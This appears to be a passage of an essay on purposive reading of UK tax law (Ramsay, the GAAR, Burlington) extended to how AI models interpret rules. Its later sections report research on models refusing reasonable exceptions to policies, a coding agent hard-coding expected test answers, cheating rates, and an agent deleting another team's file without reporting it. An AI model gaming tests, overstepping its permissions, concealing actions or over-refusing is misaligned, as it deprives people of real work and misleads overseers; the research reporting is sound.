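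He then asked who had been working Sulpetro's share of the field. The answer could not depend on who physically extracted the oil, because BP had been doing that for all the licence holders even before 1986. Sulpetro had borne every cost and risk, made the decisions and owned the oil as soon as it came out, while its subsidiary was a "risk-free puppet". Its contract with the subsidiary gave it the right to do this. Lord Briggs denied that he was ignoring the legal separation between the two companies, because his analysis rested on their contract. BP had paid for exactly what Sulpetro had enjoyed, and the payments were part of the price.

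Lord Briggs has the better argument on method. Lady Rose described the *Ramsay* principle as a way of neutralising avoidance schemes and noted that nobody had suggested it applied. But since *Barclays Mercantile*, the principle has not depended on there being an avoidance scheme. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard asks why the court should hesitate to apply the principle here if it is just ordinary interpretation. Lady Rose's result is easier to defend than her method, because the arguments from Article 13 give a good textual reason for reading Article 6 narrowly. Lord Briggs declined to deal with those arguments in detail.

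### How generally to state a purpose

The purpose of almost any provision can be described at several levels of generality. At the broadest level, the Act that gives a bakery £1,000 for each "new employee" is meant to reduce unemployment. A bakery that was about to dismiss five people but decides to keep them has reduced unemployment as much as if it had hired five. But it has no new employees, and a court that gave it £5,000 would be applying the policy while ignoring the words of the Act. At the narrowest level, a judge could say that the purpose is to pay employers who sign new contracts of employment. That only repeats the literal reading, and the bakery that rehired its staff on Monday would win. The purpose "to reward employers for adding to their workforce" lies between the two and is specific enough to decide both cases.

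HMRC's arguments in *Mayes* and *HFFX* relied on purposes that were too general. Most tax rules share, to some degree, the aims of "the right amount of tax over the life of the policy" and "tax in line with commercial reality", so these aims do not help a court decide which facts matter under a particular section. The purpose in *UBS* did help, because it was narrower and concerned shares that were hard to value.

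A useful way to test a proposed purpose is to ask whether it explains the details of the provision. In *Rossendale*, the aim of filling empty buildings explained the exemptions. The aim of taxing partners by commercial reality does not explain why a definition refers to their rights, or why there is no way to adjust a past year. The test can be inconclusive, as in *Royal Bank of Canada*, where Lord Briggs's purpose explained the mention of livestock and the majority's reading explained Article 13.

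Scalia's objection also applies to the choice of level, but Sir Launcelot Henderson's decisions suggest that the choice doesn't depend mainly on a judge's temperament. He found for HMRC in *Altrad* and against it in *Elborne*. In *BlueCrest*, he found against HMRC on section 850 but for it on section 687.

### The complaint that nobody can predict the result

Critics say that a method with so many possible outcomes leaves taxpayers unsure which to expect. Dixon (2013) thinks HMRC was mostly winning in the years around *Mayes*, but concedes in *The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule in tax* that there is a "luck of the draw" in whether a particular provision's wording lets it win. The barrister Graham Aaronson worried in 2011 that judges were straining purposive interpretation to defeat schemes they disliked, according to Mondaq's *The GAAR Study* (2011).

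The cases partly support this. In *Mayes*, *Elborne* and *Royal Bank of Canada*, the winning side changed on appeal, and Mrs Elborne's executors waited fifteen years after her death for the Court of Appeal's decision. In *HFFX*, by contrast, every tribunal and court reached the same conclusions on sections 850 and 687.

Lord Walker replied in the 2011 Supreme Court case *Tower MCashback* that people who plan to avoid tax bring the uncertainty on themselves. Dixon agrees, and calls the demand for certainty in tax special pleading, since businesses put up with vague rules on negligence, employment, and health and safety. That is a fair answer to Mr Mayes, who bought a prearranged seven-step product, but not to the Royal Bank of Canada, which had made a loan and recovered what it could from a failed borrower.

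The limits on purposive reading protect taxpayers like the bank and leave choices about tax to Parliament. In *BlueCrest* Sir Launcelot pointed out that Parliament had set corporation tax well below the top rate of income tax. He said that if partners give a company a genuine share of their profits for real commercial reasons, HMRC's remedy is a change in the law. Parliament changed the partnership rules in 2014.

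The drawback of this protection is that new legislation usually comes too late to reach the scheme that prompted it. Mr Mayes kept his £1.8 million deduction and other taxpayers bore the cost, although a similar scheme today would also have to survive the general anti-abuse rule. The limits also do not make every case predictable. An adviser cannot tell from a word like "right" or "entitled" whether a court will give it a practical meaning, and has to work out the word's purpose in the provision. With section 850, an adviser could have done this before anyone designed HFFX's plan, because the need to divide each year's profit completely was already in the Act.

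## The general anti-abuse rule as a backstop

A scheme like Mr Mayes's would now have to pass a second test. Even if a court finds that a provision, read by its purpose, allows a tax advantage, HMRC may still be able to cancel the advantage under the general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) in Part 5 of the *Finance Act 2013*. The rule applies to arrangements entered into on or after 17 July 2013.

The GAAR cancels only those advantages that would arise without it, so logically it applies only if purposive reading has failed to defeat a scheme. The order is looser in practice. According to its *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020), HMRC expects to argue the GAAR alongside its other arguments. If a scheme looks clearly abusive, HMRC may invoke the rule without first establishing whether the scheme would otherwise work.

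### The statutory test

The GAAR applies to "tax arrangements", which are those that reasonably appear to have a tax advantage as a main purpose. They must also be "abusive", meaning that entering into them or carrying them out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". A tribunal considers all the circumstances, including whether the results fit the principles and policy of the tax provisions, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. Before HMRC can finally counteract the advantage, a designated officer must take the case forward and an independent advisory panel must give an opinion. HMRC may then make "just and reasonable" adjustments. If the taxpayer appeals, HMRC must prove that the arrangements were abusive and the adjustments fair, and the tribunal must take the panel's opinion into account.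 For arrangements made since 15 September 2016, a taxpayer who claimed the advantage in a return also owes a penalty of 60% of its value.

The double use of "reasonable" is deliberate. HMRC fails if somebody could reasonably defend the arrangement, even if the tribunal would not. The rule therefore does not apply where reasonable people disagree about an arrangement, as Freedman expects them to about finance leasing. HMRC also accepts that a hairdresser may take tax into account when choosing between trading alone and setting up a company.

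The bakery example shows how the two defences fit together. Suppose the Act that pays £1,000 for each "new employee" defines the term as anyone whose contract of employment began in the past month. A court could hardly read such a precise definition as excluding staff whom a bakery dismissed on Friday and rehired on Monday.

| What the bakery does | Purposive reading | GAAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hires ten extra people because of the relief | Allows the relief | Not abusive |
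| Rehires its fifty staff, where the Act does not define "new employee" | Denies the relief | Not needed |
| Rehires its fifty staff, where the Act defines the term by contract date | Allows the relief | Cancels the £50,000 and adds a £30,000 penalty |
| Has ten unemployed people register before it hires them, as the Act requires | Allows the relief | Probably not abusive |

In the last row, the registration has no purpose except tax, but it produces the result Parliament wanted. HMRC takes a similar view of "bear traps", its term for cases where a straightforward transaction would trigger an inappropriate tax charge. It does not generally regard taxpayers as abusing the law when they take contrived steps to avoid being taxed on more than their real gain.

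According to HMRC's guidance, the GAAR limits the freedom that Lord Tomlin described in the *Duke of Westminster* case. People may still arrange their affairs to pay less tax, but they are no longer free to do so by whatever lawful means they choose, however contrived.

### Why Parliament wanted a backstop

In December 2010, the government asked the barrister Graham Aaronson to study whether the UK needed a general rule against tax avoidance. His group reported in November 2011, after the Court of Appeal had decided *Mayes* that April. Freedman, a member of the group, describes *Mayes* as perhaps the classic example of judges refusing to go beyond a narrow purposive reading. Lord Justice Toulson said the scheme in that case produced "a windfall which Parliament cannot have foreseen or intended".

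That remark shows what the GAAR can add. HMRC lost to Mr Mayes because the courts could not identify any purpose of the insurance code that his claim defeated. Under section 207(4) of the 2013 Act, a tax loss much larger than the economic loss may indicate abuse if it is reasonable to assume that Parliament did not anticipate such a result. A tribunal can often decide that even when it cannot say what the provision was for.

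Aaronson also wanted to keep judges from overusing purposive reading. When judges strain the words of a statute to defeat an outrageous scheme, later courts have to apply the strained reading to ordinary transactions, and the uncertainty spreads to "the centre ground of responsible tax planning". With a separate rule for the worst schemes, judges would have less reason to strain the words. This is a good argument for a backstop, even one that is rarely used, although it is hard to measure whether judges have become more restrained since 2013.

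Sir Launcelot Henderson, another member of Aaronson's group, gave the judgment in *Elborne*, the 2026 case about the home loan scheme. HMRC had relied on *Rossendale* to argue that the steps were really one arrangement for keeping the house while avoiding tax. According to Charles Russell Speechlys, the court called this approach "clearly untenable" and considered it too general and unconnected to the words of the statute. The court found for the executors, which Sir Launcelot admitted was "an unexpected conclusion" (Today's Wills and Probate).

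The court pointed out that Mrs Elborne had carried out the scheme before Parliament introduced either the rules requiring disclosure of avoidance schemes or the GAAR. According to Solicitors Journal, either might have changed the outcome. Charles Russell Speechlys goes further and says the scheme succeeded only because it predated the GAAR, which is likely but unproven. A new scheme like this would look contrived, since the owner sells a house that she never leaves and her estate deducts a debt for which she received nothing she could spend. But the GAAR does not help HMRC with the home loan schemes that families set up around 2003, even if the owner is still alive, because it applies only to arrangements entered into since its introduction.

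### Hoffmann and Freedman on what Parliament intended

Lord Hoffmann's 2005 article contains the best argument against a backstop. He argues that Parliament can express an intention to impose a tax only by passing a statute that means the tax is due. If a court reads the statute properly, with attention to its purpose, and finds that the statute does not cover a transaction, then Parliament has not taxed that transaction. It follows that nobody can successfully avoid a tax that Parliament intended to impose.

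Lord Hoffmann accepted that the results could be unsatisfactory. "Sometimes there are holes in the net", he wrote in a passage that the Court of Appeal cited in *Mayes*, and courts cannot fill them by appealing to what Parliament seems, more generally, to have wanted to tax. He blamed the Revenue's instructions to the drafters of the legislation. The economic effect of a transaction is usually easy to understand, but the transaction can take many intricate legal forms. The Revenue did not trust judges to recognise the effect, so it often asked for rules based on form, and then had to foresee every form a transaction could take. He proposed writing clearer charges and trusting the courts to apply them.

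Freedman agrees about the drafting but doubts that Parliament will improve it enough. Ministers want new reliefs to announce in the annual Budget, and different taxes and reliefs have conflicting aims. When the government consults tax advisers on a draft, they usually ask for more detail because they think it will bring certainty. The courts therefore still have to apply provisions with no clear principle behind them, and judges differ on whether to let an avoidance scheme succeed, as in *Mayes*, or stretch the words to defeat it.

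In *Tower MCashback*, for example, the Supreme Court and the Special Commissioner, Howard Nowlan, found against the taxpayer on whether it had incurred expenditure, while the Court of Appeal and the High Court judge, Sir Launcelot Henderson, would have found in its favour. Nowlan and Henderson both later joined Aaronson's group. As serving judges, they took no public position on whether to have a GAAR, but they agreed that the proposed version was the most suitable if there was to be one.

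Freedman's case for a statutory rule is mainly constitutional. Judges should not invent a general principle against avoidance, as they came close to doing after *Furniss*, but Parliament can give them one and set its limits. This answers Lord Hoffmann's main objection, because a court that cancels an abusive tax advantage under the 2013 provision is giving effect to what Parliament enacted. Lord Hoffmann seems to have accepted this. He served on Aaronson's advisory committee, and as a judge in Hong Kong he had praised that territory's general rule as a "powerful and flexible weapon".

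His argument still raises a practical difficulty, because the GAAR requires a tribunal to consider the principles and policy behind the tax provisions, and a general rule cannot supply a policy that Parliament never had. Some critics also see the GAAR as a way to fill gaps in shoddy legislation. Freedman replies that it should encourage better drafting, because it works fully only if the underlying law is coherent. This seems optimistic, since a government that can rely on a backstop may take less care over the original provision. The more convincing reply is that a tribunal can consider more than policy, including the contrived steps and the gap between the tax loss and the real loss, both of which were obvious in *Mayes*.

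### How much work each defence does

Purposive reading comes first logically, but it is harder to show that it stops the most avoidance, because there seems to be no published count of avoidance disputes by ground of decision. The examples under Tax Journal's *Ramsay* heading show that HMRC and the tribunals still use the approach regularly. In *Grand Smile Design*, a tribunal upheld tax demands under the "loan charge", a tax on disguised pay, because it read the legislation as requiring a genuine economic cost.

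HMRC does not always win these cases. Tax Journal's *When Ramsay does not rescue HMRC* describes a scheme in which three family trusts used a limited liability partnership that went into liquidation. Moving an asset into the partnership was tax-free, but the rule that made it so stopped applying on liquidation, so the gain that had built up before the move was supposed to escape tax. HMRC argued that the partnership had never carried on a business with a view to profit, but the argument failed despite HMRC's reliance on *Ramsay*.

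No court or tribunal appears to have published a decision applying the GAAR by late 2026. The best-known results are opinions from the advisory panel, which does not decide appeals. International Tax Review reported in *Boost for HMRC after first GAAR ruling* that the panel's first opinion, on rewarding employees through trusts, favoured HMRC and reinforced the Supreme Court's decision in *Rangers*. According to the government's GAAR collection page, HMRC publishes an opinion only if it can anonymise it, so the published record may be incomplete.

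The lack of judgments leaves the GAAR's strength in a contested case unknown, but it does not show that the rule is useless. Tax disputes take so long that *Watts* and *Elborne*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2025 and 2026, were about transactions from 2003, a decade before the rule existed. When HMRC argues both defences and wins on the ordinary reading, the tribunal does not need to decide whether the scheme was abusive. HMRC also describes the rule's primary aim as deterrence, and schemes that are deterred never reach a court.

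Parliament counters much of the remaining avoidance with rules targeted at particular kinds. One is Part 7A, the 2011 legislation on disguised pay, which came just too late to apply to Mr Currell's loan. Another, the "transactions in securities" regime, lets HMRC tax some capital receipts from companies as income. In *Oscroft*, the First-tier Tribunal agreed with HMRC that the regime applied to four taxpayers, but HMRC lost because it had issued its assessments too late (Ross Martin's *HMRC lose anti avoidance case due to assessments being out of time*).

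Nobody seems to know what share of avoidance these rules prevent, but it is probably large, since taxpayers and advisers can read them in advance and drop the schemes they cover. The GAAR does not apply to every tax. It does not cover business rates, so the councils in *Rossendale* could not have relied on it even if the landlords had granted their leases after 2013. On this evidence, the Ramsay approach is the first defence in the order of the legal questions, but it has not been shown to defeat the most schemes.

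### Burlington and the purpose of an anti-abuse clause

Courts must read even an express rule against abuse in light of its purpose. *The Commissioners for HMRC v Burlington Loan Management DAC* (2026), which reached the Court of Appeal, concerned interest owed by the London arm of Lehman Brothers, the American bank that collapsed in 2008. A Cayman Islands company in liquidation was entitled to about £90.7 million of this interest, but the payer would have to deduct 20% UK withholding tax, which the company could not reclaim. In 2018 the company's liquidators sold the right to the interest through a broker to Burlington, an Irish investment company. Under the UK-Ireland tax treaty, an Irish resident who beneficially owns such interest pays tax on it only in Ireland.

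Burlington paid £83.55 million and received £72.6 million after £18.1 million of tax was withheld. It would make a profit of about £7 million if the exemption applied and the tax was refunded, and lose about £11 million otherwise. HMRC refused the refund under Article 12(5) of the treaty, which denies the exemption if a main purpose of anyone concerned in assigning the debt was "to take advantage of" the article. HMRC took that phrase to mean simply obtaining the article's benefit.

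The court unanimously found for Burlington. Lord Justice Snowden assumed that reclaiming the tax was one of Burlington's main purposes, but held that to "take advantage" of the exemption meant to obtain it in a way contrary to the treaty's object and purpose. Otherwise, the treaty would grant Irish investors an exemption and withdraw it from those who relied on it when setting a price. One purpose of the treaty was to encourage capital to move between the two countries, and the exemption did this by letting an established Irish investor offer more for a British debt.

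He contrasted Burlington with a "conduit" company. Suppose the Cayman company had set up an Irish subsidiary, transferred the debt to it for a nominal sum, and taken the untaxed interest back as a dividend. The subsidiary could meet the wording of the exemption because it was resident in Ireland and owned the interest, but the Cayman company would get the benefit. Article 12(5) would plainly apply to that arrangement, even if a court read the clause narrowly.

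Burlington argued that the clause covered only artificial transactions, but the court found no such limit in the wording, and the clause's purpose and history also counted against the argument. The original 1976 version applied only to assignments made without genuine commercial reasons. The two governments removed that condition in 1998, so they must have expected the clause to catch some commercial deals.

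Lady Justice Falk, who agreed with him, connected the decision to rules in UK statutes that deny a relief to people with a tax-saving purpose. One such rule can deny a company tax relief for the interest on a loan. Companies consider the relief when they decide whether to borrow, and she had said in an earlier case that directors might be wrong to ignore it. Parliament cannot have meant to give the relief and then deny it to every company that considered it, so she had written that "something more is needed" for the rule to apply.

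She distinguished *Fisher*, in which a family moved its telephone betting business to Gibraltar to escape UK betting duty. The tax rules in that case were designed to prevent avoidance through transfers of assets abroad, and nothing in them was meant to give the family the saving it wanted.

The law firm Weil thinks the reasoning in *Burlington* could extend to other rules based on a taxpayer's purpose. That may be difficult, because the case concerned a treaty and the court relied heavily on the phrase "take advantage of", which other rules may not contain. Lady Justice Falk expressly left open what would have happened without those words. Parliament wrote the distinction between aiming to save tax and abuse into the GAAR, so a tribunal does not need to infer it. A main purpose of saving tax makes an arrangement eligible for challenge, but HMRC must also prove abuse, and the tribunal must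 consider what the relevant tax provision was meant to achieve.

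## Whether AI models read rules by their purpose

Judges who read a tax provision by its purpose can draw on the rest of the Act, its history and decades of earlier cases, but an AI language model often has to apply a one-sentence rule that comes with no explanation.

### How a written rule reaches a model

The most direct way to give a model a rule is to write it into the instructions for a task. A shirt company might tell its customer service model to accept returns only if the shirt is in its original condition. The model then works from that sentence, the customer's message and what it learned in training.

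More general rules come from the developer's specification. The developer can put these in the model's instructions too, but it can also train the model to follow them, so that nobody has to repeat them in each conversation. One method is Constitutional AI, from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, set out its steps:

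1. People write a list of principles, called a constitution.
2. A model answers a wide range of potentially harmful requests.
3. A copy of the model criticises each answer in light of a randomly selected principle, and the model revises the answer. They repeat this several times.
4. The developer trains a new model on the revised answers.
5. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model decides which of the two fits a random principle better. Further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely.

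In steps 3 and 5 a model has to interpret the principle, and the new model learns from that interpretation, right or wrong. If the judging model takes "minimise harm" to cover only physical harm, training will do little to discourage insults. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that models act much like judges because they interpret language and choose among possible courses of action. But He and colleagues point out that such a constitution has no legislative history. Lord Reed relied on that kind of history in *UBS* to work out why Parliament had exempted restricted shares.

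### Fifty-six rules and five judges

He and colleagues tested how judge models interpret such principles. They took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and reworded them as requirements, such as "Your response must not be threatening or aggressive." The judges were five medium-sized models that anyone can download: two Qwen models from Alibaba, two Gemma models from Google and one Llama model from Meta. Each judge read exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and decided whether the answer complied with a rule.

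The judges first gave a verdict without guidance on interpretation, then judged the same answer under each of two instructions. The "Narrow" instruction was to apply the ordinary meaning of the words and not to guess at any broader intention. The "Broad" instruction was to serve the purpose of the rule, even if that meant departing from the text. The researchers kept only the conversations in which these two instructions produced opposite verdicts, and checked which one the unguided verdict matched. Scores could range from −1, for a judge that always matched Narrow, to +1, for one that always matched Broad.

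All five models leaned towards Broad on average across the 56 rules, some more strongly than others. Broad readings dominated entirely for the rules on supporting "life, liberty, and personal security" and on minimising existential risks for humanity. Most models leaned the other way on a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism, and on one against offending non-western cultural traditions. Perhaps a rule that names particular faults gives a judge more wording to apply, but four rules are too few to establish that.

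The judges often disagreed. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five judges dissented in more than half of the conversations. The share with a dissent was 94% for the rule that an answer must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". It was 21% even for the rule on respecting freedom of thought and expression, which was one of the rules with the least disagreement.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from the rewording. Under Anthropic's original principles, a judge chose the better of two answers, whereas the reworded versions are requirements that every answer must meet. A judge who reads the equality rule literally would fail a pancake recipe, because the recipe recognises no right to anything. A judge who considers the rule's purpose would let it pass. The original wording mostly avoids this problem, because two pancake recipes would not differ on equality.

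For the five rules with the most disagreement, He and colleagues ran 5,000 conversations and measured whether guidance helped. In the table, 0 means all five judges agreed, 0.72 means one dissented, and 0.97 means they split three to two.

| What the rule requires | No guidance | Read by ordinary meaning | Read by purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
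| Recognition of a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| A desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Flexibility and a preference for human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Telling the AI judges to read by purpose produced better agreement on three rules, and telling them to read by ordinary meaning produced better agreement on the other two. On the last rule, telling them to follow the purpose did not help at all. The models may have looked for a purpose and found different ones, as the human judges did in *Barclays Mercantile*.

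Rewriting a rule can reduce disagreement more than guidance does. In a separate test with one judge model and twelve methods of interpretation, changing "discourage and oppose torture" to "not promote or condone torture" cut the average disagreement from 0.27 to 0.03. The pancake recipe complies with the new wording because it doesn't promote or condone torture. But rewriting a rule only to increase agreement can destroy its purpose. One automated method turned a rule about minimising long-term risks for humanity into a requirement that every answer include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. The new rule is easy to check, but the people who compared the two versions mostly thought that the meaning had changed significantly.

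### Why a broad reading may not be a purposive one

The models leaned towards the Broad instruction, which was about purpose, and this suggests that by default they read rules by their purpose. The label "Broad" is misleading, however, because a provision's purpose can make it narrower. For example, the purposive reading of "new employee" is the narrower one because it leaves out the bakery's rehired staff.

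A very broad reading can defeat a rule's purpose. He and colleagues describe a conversation in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, played a robot operating a lift. Its rules were Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. The model shut a couple in the lift when it learned of a deadly virus outside, and was still refusing to let them out after sixteen hours of the story. The law's wording can cover an infection the couple might catch outside, but it is hard to believe that anyone would write such a law to imprison people.

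The score in the 56-rule study does not separate cases where purpose extended a rule from cases where it limited one. There is also some evidence that the judges favoured wide readings as such. When the researchers compared the unguided verdicts with all twelve methods of interpretation, "General Terms", an instruction to apply general language broadly that does not mention purpose, was often among the closest matches. "Omitted Case", an instruction not to stretch a principle to situations it does not address, was often among the worst. The lean towards Broad is therefore weaker evidence of purposive reading than it first appears.

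### The guide dog and the parrot

A better test needs one case that falls within a rule's wording but outside its purpose, and another where the reverse is true. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025, extended in August 2026) used four everyday rules, including a restaurant's notice saying "Dogs are forbidden". The restaurant introduced the rule to stop noisy pets disturbing customers.

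| Who comes in | Breaks the words | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A customer with a noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| A disabled customer with a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| A customer with a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| Two friends having lunch | No | No |

The researchers asked 115 people and four models from 2024 to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that the customer broke the rule. Half of the material came from a published study that might have been in the models' training data. The researchers wrote the other half after the models' training cutoff, so the models could not have memorised it.

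A rule's wording and its purpose both affected every model's ratings, as they did people's. On the published cases, breaking the wording raised the models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points, and defeating the purpose raised them by 1.7 to 2.6. The two effects were closer on the new cases, at 2.6 to 3.5 points for wording and 2.4 to 3.2 for purpose. People also gave the wording slightly less weight in the new cases, which the researchers had not expected. The models shifted in the same direction, which is good evidence that they were responding to the cases themselves.

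The models differed considerably in how literally they read the rules. In a second experiment with yes-or-no answers, Claude 3 Opus answered that the rule had been broken in 89% to 98% of cases like the service dog, but in only 18% to 24% of cases like the parrot. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave that answer in 54% to 70% of cases like the service dog and 46% to 49% of cases like the parrot. The figures are ranges because they varied with whether the model was instructed to answer quickly or to reflect first.

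A British court would probably treat the service dog and the parrot differently. It could let the service dog in by reading an unstated limit into "dogs", as Lord Reed did with "provision" in *UBS*, but it could hardly hold that a parrot is a dog. Gemini ruled against the parrot about half the time, which went further than the Ramsay approach would, while Claude's verdicts on the service dog were more literal than the approach requires. The models in these experiments judged somebody else's conduct, so the results do not show what a model does when it could itself gain from gaming a rule.

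The researchers found similar results in five recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which they tested at low, medium and high reasoning settings. Words and purpose mattered at every setting, and extra reasoning made no detectable difference for most of the models. For Claude Sonnet 5, the estimated effect of the words fell from 0.79 to 0.69, where 1 means that the words settled every verdict. In an earlier experiment with similar cases, the figure for people was 0.48 when they had to answer within four seconds and 0.66 when they had to wait fifteen seconds before answering.

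### Where models proved literal

Models look much more literal when they have to act on a rule themselves. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave six scenarios to 303 people and to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each scenario had ten versions, which departed from a policy to different degrees. In one scenario, a shirt company takes returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that was torn when it arrived. About 73% of people would process the return, but the models refused in the vast majority of cases. In another, a friend asks for flour for a birthday cake and says not to pay more than $10. When the flour cost $10.01, 92% of people bought it, but the models almost always declined, with GPT-4o explaining that the extra cent might upset the friend.

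People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and degree, less often than the Claude models in 58, Llama in 55 and Gemini in 48. People also responded to how far a case departed from the rule. For example, 60% approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside a company's delivery area but only 9% approved one 15 miles outside it, while the models' answers barely changed.

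The refusals in these scenarios show that models are rigid, but only some of them show that models ignore purpose. The shirt scenario is a good test of purposive reading. The policy presumably exists to stop customers returning clothes that they have worn or damaged, and "original condition" can easily mean the condition in which the shirt arrived. A model that refuses the return has missed a reading that the words allow. In the flour scenario, no reading of "$10" includes $10.01. People who buy the flour are making an exception to the rule, which a court applying a tax threshold would not do. The 79% of people who approved welfare benefits for a family that earned one dollar too much were also making an exception.

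Experiments with models as judges also need careful interpretation. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas sympathy had some influence on the human judges. "The AI was a formalist," Posner said in a 2026 lecture, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* But a formalist in this sense may still read a statute by its purpose. A judge who applies the Ramsay approach should also ignore how sympathetic a defendant is, because that has nothing to do with what a provision is for.

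Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar rigidity in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. This is worrying for anyone hoping to correct literal reading with a general instruction to be fair.

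### The default reading and what changes it

The 56-rule study found a lean towards purpose, while Nunes and colleagues found that the words usually matter more. I think the results differ mostly because the studies used different rules. "Dogs are forbidden" has a clear literal meaning, which a model can apply without knowing why the restaurant forbids them. "Support and encourage life, liberty, and personal security" means very little apart from its aims, so a judge has to consider them. If this is right, models will tend to be most literal about precise rules. Those are also the easiest to game, because their wording makes clear what somebody must do to stay within it.

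The default also varies between developers. Gemini models were the least literal in both the restaurant and exceptions experiments, although the researchers used a different version in each.

The wording of the instructions also matters, though less than one might expect in simple cases. Nunes and colleagues gave four smaller models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, four versions of the instructions and reversed the rating scale. In every version, both the words of the rule and its purpose affected the verdicts, and the words had the larger effect. However, all four models changed their verdicts somewhat when the instructions mentioned a time limit, even though it could not affect how long they had to answer. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) report in *Speaking of Language* that, on harder questions about the meaning of legal language, the leading models are less sensitive to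 phrasing than smaller ones but still give some implausible answers.

Asking a model directly about purpose seems to help. In *From Literal to Liberal*, Khan (2025) prompted a model to classify the rule and weigh the conflicting outcomes before deciding, and agreement with human judgments rose from 80% to 95%. Asking the model only to reason step by step gave 75% agreement. Khan worked alone, and the result needs repeating on a larger scale. In the exceptions experiment, telling models to reason as a virtuous person would, or to consider consequences, made little difference because the models used each ethical theory to justify refusing.

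Training worked better. DiSorbo and colleagues trained models on people's decisions, with and without the explanations people gave. The explanations were critical to making the models decide as people did. Training with just 50 explanations also made OpenAI's models decide more like people in scenarios unrelated to the one used in training.

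## Whether AI models that understand a rule's purpose still game it

Training on people's explanations can help a model that misreads rules by taking them too literally and missing what their writers intended. Models also game rules that they seem to understand. This knowing gaming is a different problem, because the model reads the rule correctly and defeats its purpose anyway.

Tax planners usually know when they are gaming a rule. The designers of the UBS scheme, for example, knew that the risk to the bankers' shares was only for show. Purposive construction defeats such planners because a judge, rather than the planner, interprets the statute and can withhold the tax advantage. An AI model, by contrast, usually acts on its own reading of its instructions. Teaching it to read them by their purpose can correct misreadings, but a model that already knows the purpose learns nothing new.

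### Making the failing tests pass

Suppose an online shop's program should charge £1 plus £2 per kilogram for postage, but gets it wrong. The developer has written three tests, which check that parcels of 1, 2 and 5 kilograms cost £3, £5 and £11. All three fail, so she tells a coding agent, an AI model that can edit files and run programs by itself, to make them pass. The agent uses what programmers call special-casing. It adds three lines to the program, which set the price to £3 if the weight is 1, £5 if it is 2 and £11 if it is 5. The tests now pass, but a 3-kilogram parcel still gets the wrong price.

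Under the two-part test in *Barclays Mercantile*, a reader first construes the instruction. A developer tests a few parcels because she cannot check every possible one. The purpose of her instruction is to get a program that calculates postage correctly, and the passes matter to her only as evidence that it does. That purpose also explains details such as why she tests three weights and not one. "Keep the shop's customers happy" would be too general a statement of the purpose, since it might justify cutting the prices, and "produce three passes" only repeats the instruction's words.

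The reader then describes the work realistically. The agent copied the developer's three answers into the program and ran the tests. A test is supposed to compare the answer a program works out with the answer the developer expects. Here the program only returned the developer's own answers, much as the money in a circular tax scheme returns to the lender, so the tests passed only in a formal sense, like the loss made by W T Ramsay Ltd.

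| What the agent does | All the tests pass | The postage is right |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the calculation | Yes | Yes |
| Returns the three expected answers | Yes | Only for the three weights tested |
| Corrects the calculation and reports that one test expects the wrong price | No | Yes |

Whether storing answers counts as gaming depends on the purpose of the instruction, not the form of the code. A program that names the month from its number can properly store all twelve names, because there are no other cases.

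The postage case is much easier than *UBS*, where the courts had to infer the purpose from decades of legislation. It has one author with one obvious aim, and there is no respectable argument for the other side. A model that can write the program can presumably judge the case too, so it is puzzling that an agent would still game the rule.

### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking, or cheating, is when an AI model games the test or score that measures its work. The AI testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports tracker rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus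 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate. The figures are uncertain because there are so few scenarios, and the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

These rates do not show whether a model misread a rule or knowingly gamed it. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The agent may have misunderstood what it was allowed to delete, or it may have understood and wanted to finish the task. NIST, the US standards institute, says that when it counts cheating in evaluations, it does not try to analyse whether the model understood, or should have understood, that a solution broke the task's implicit expectations.

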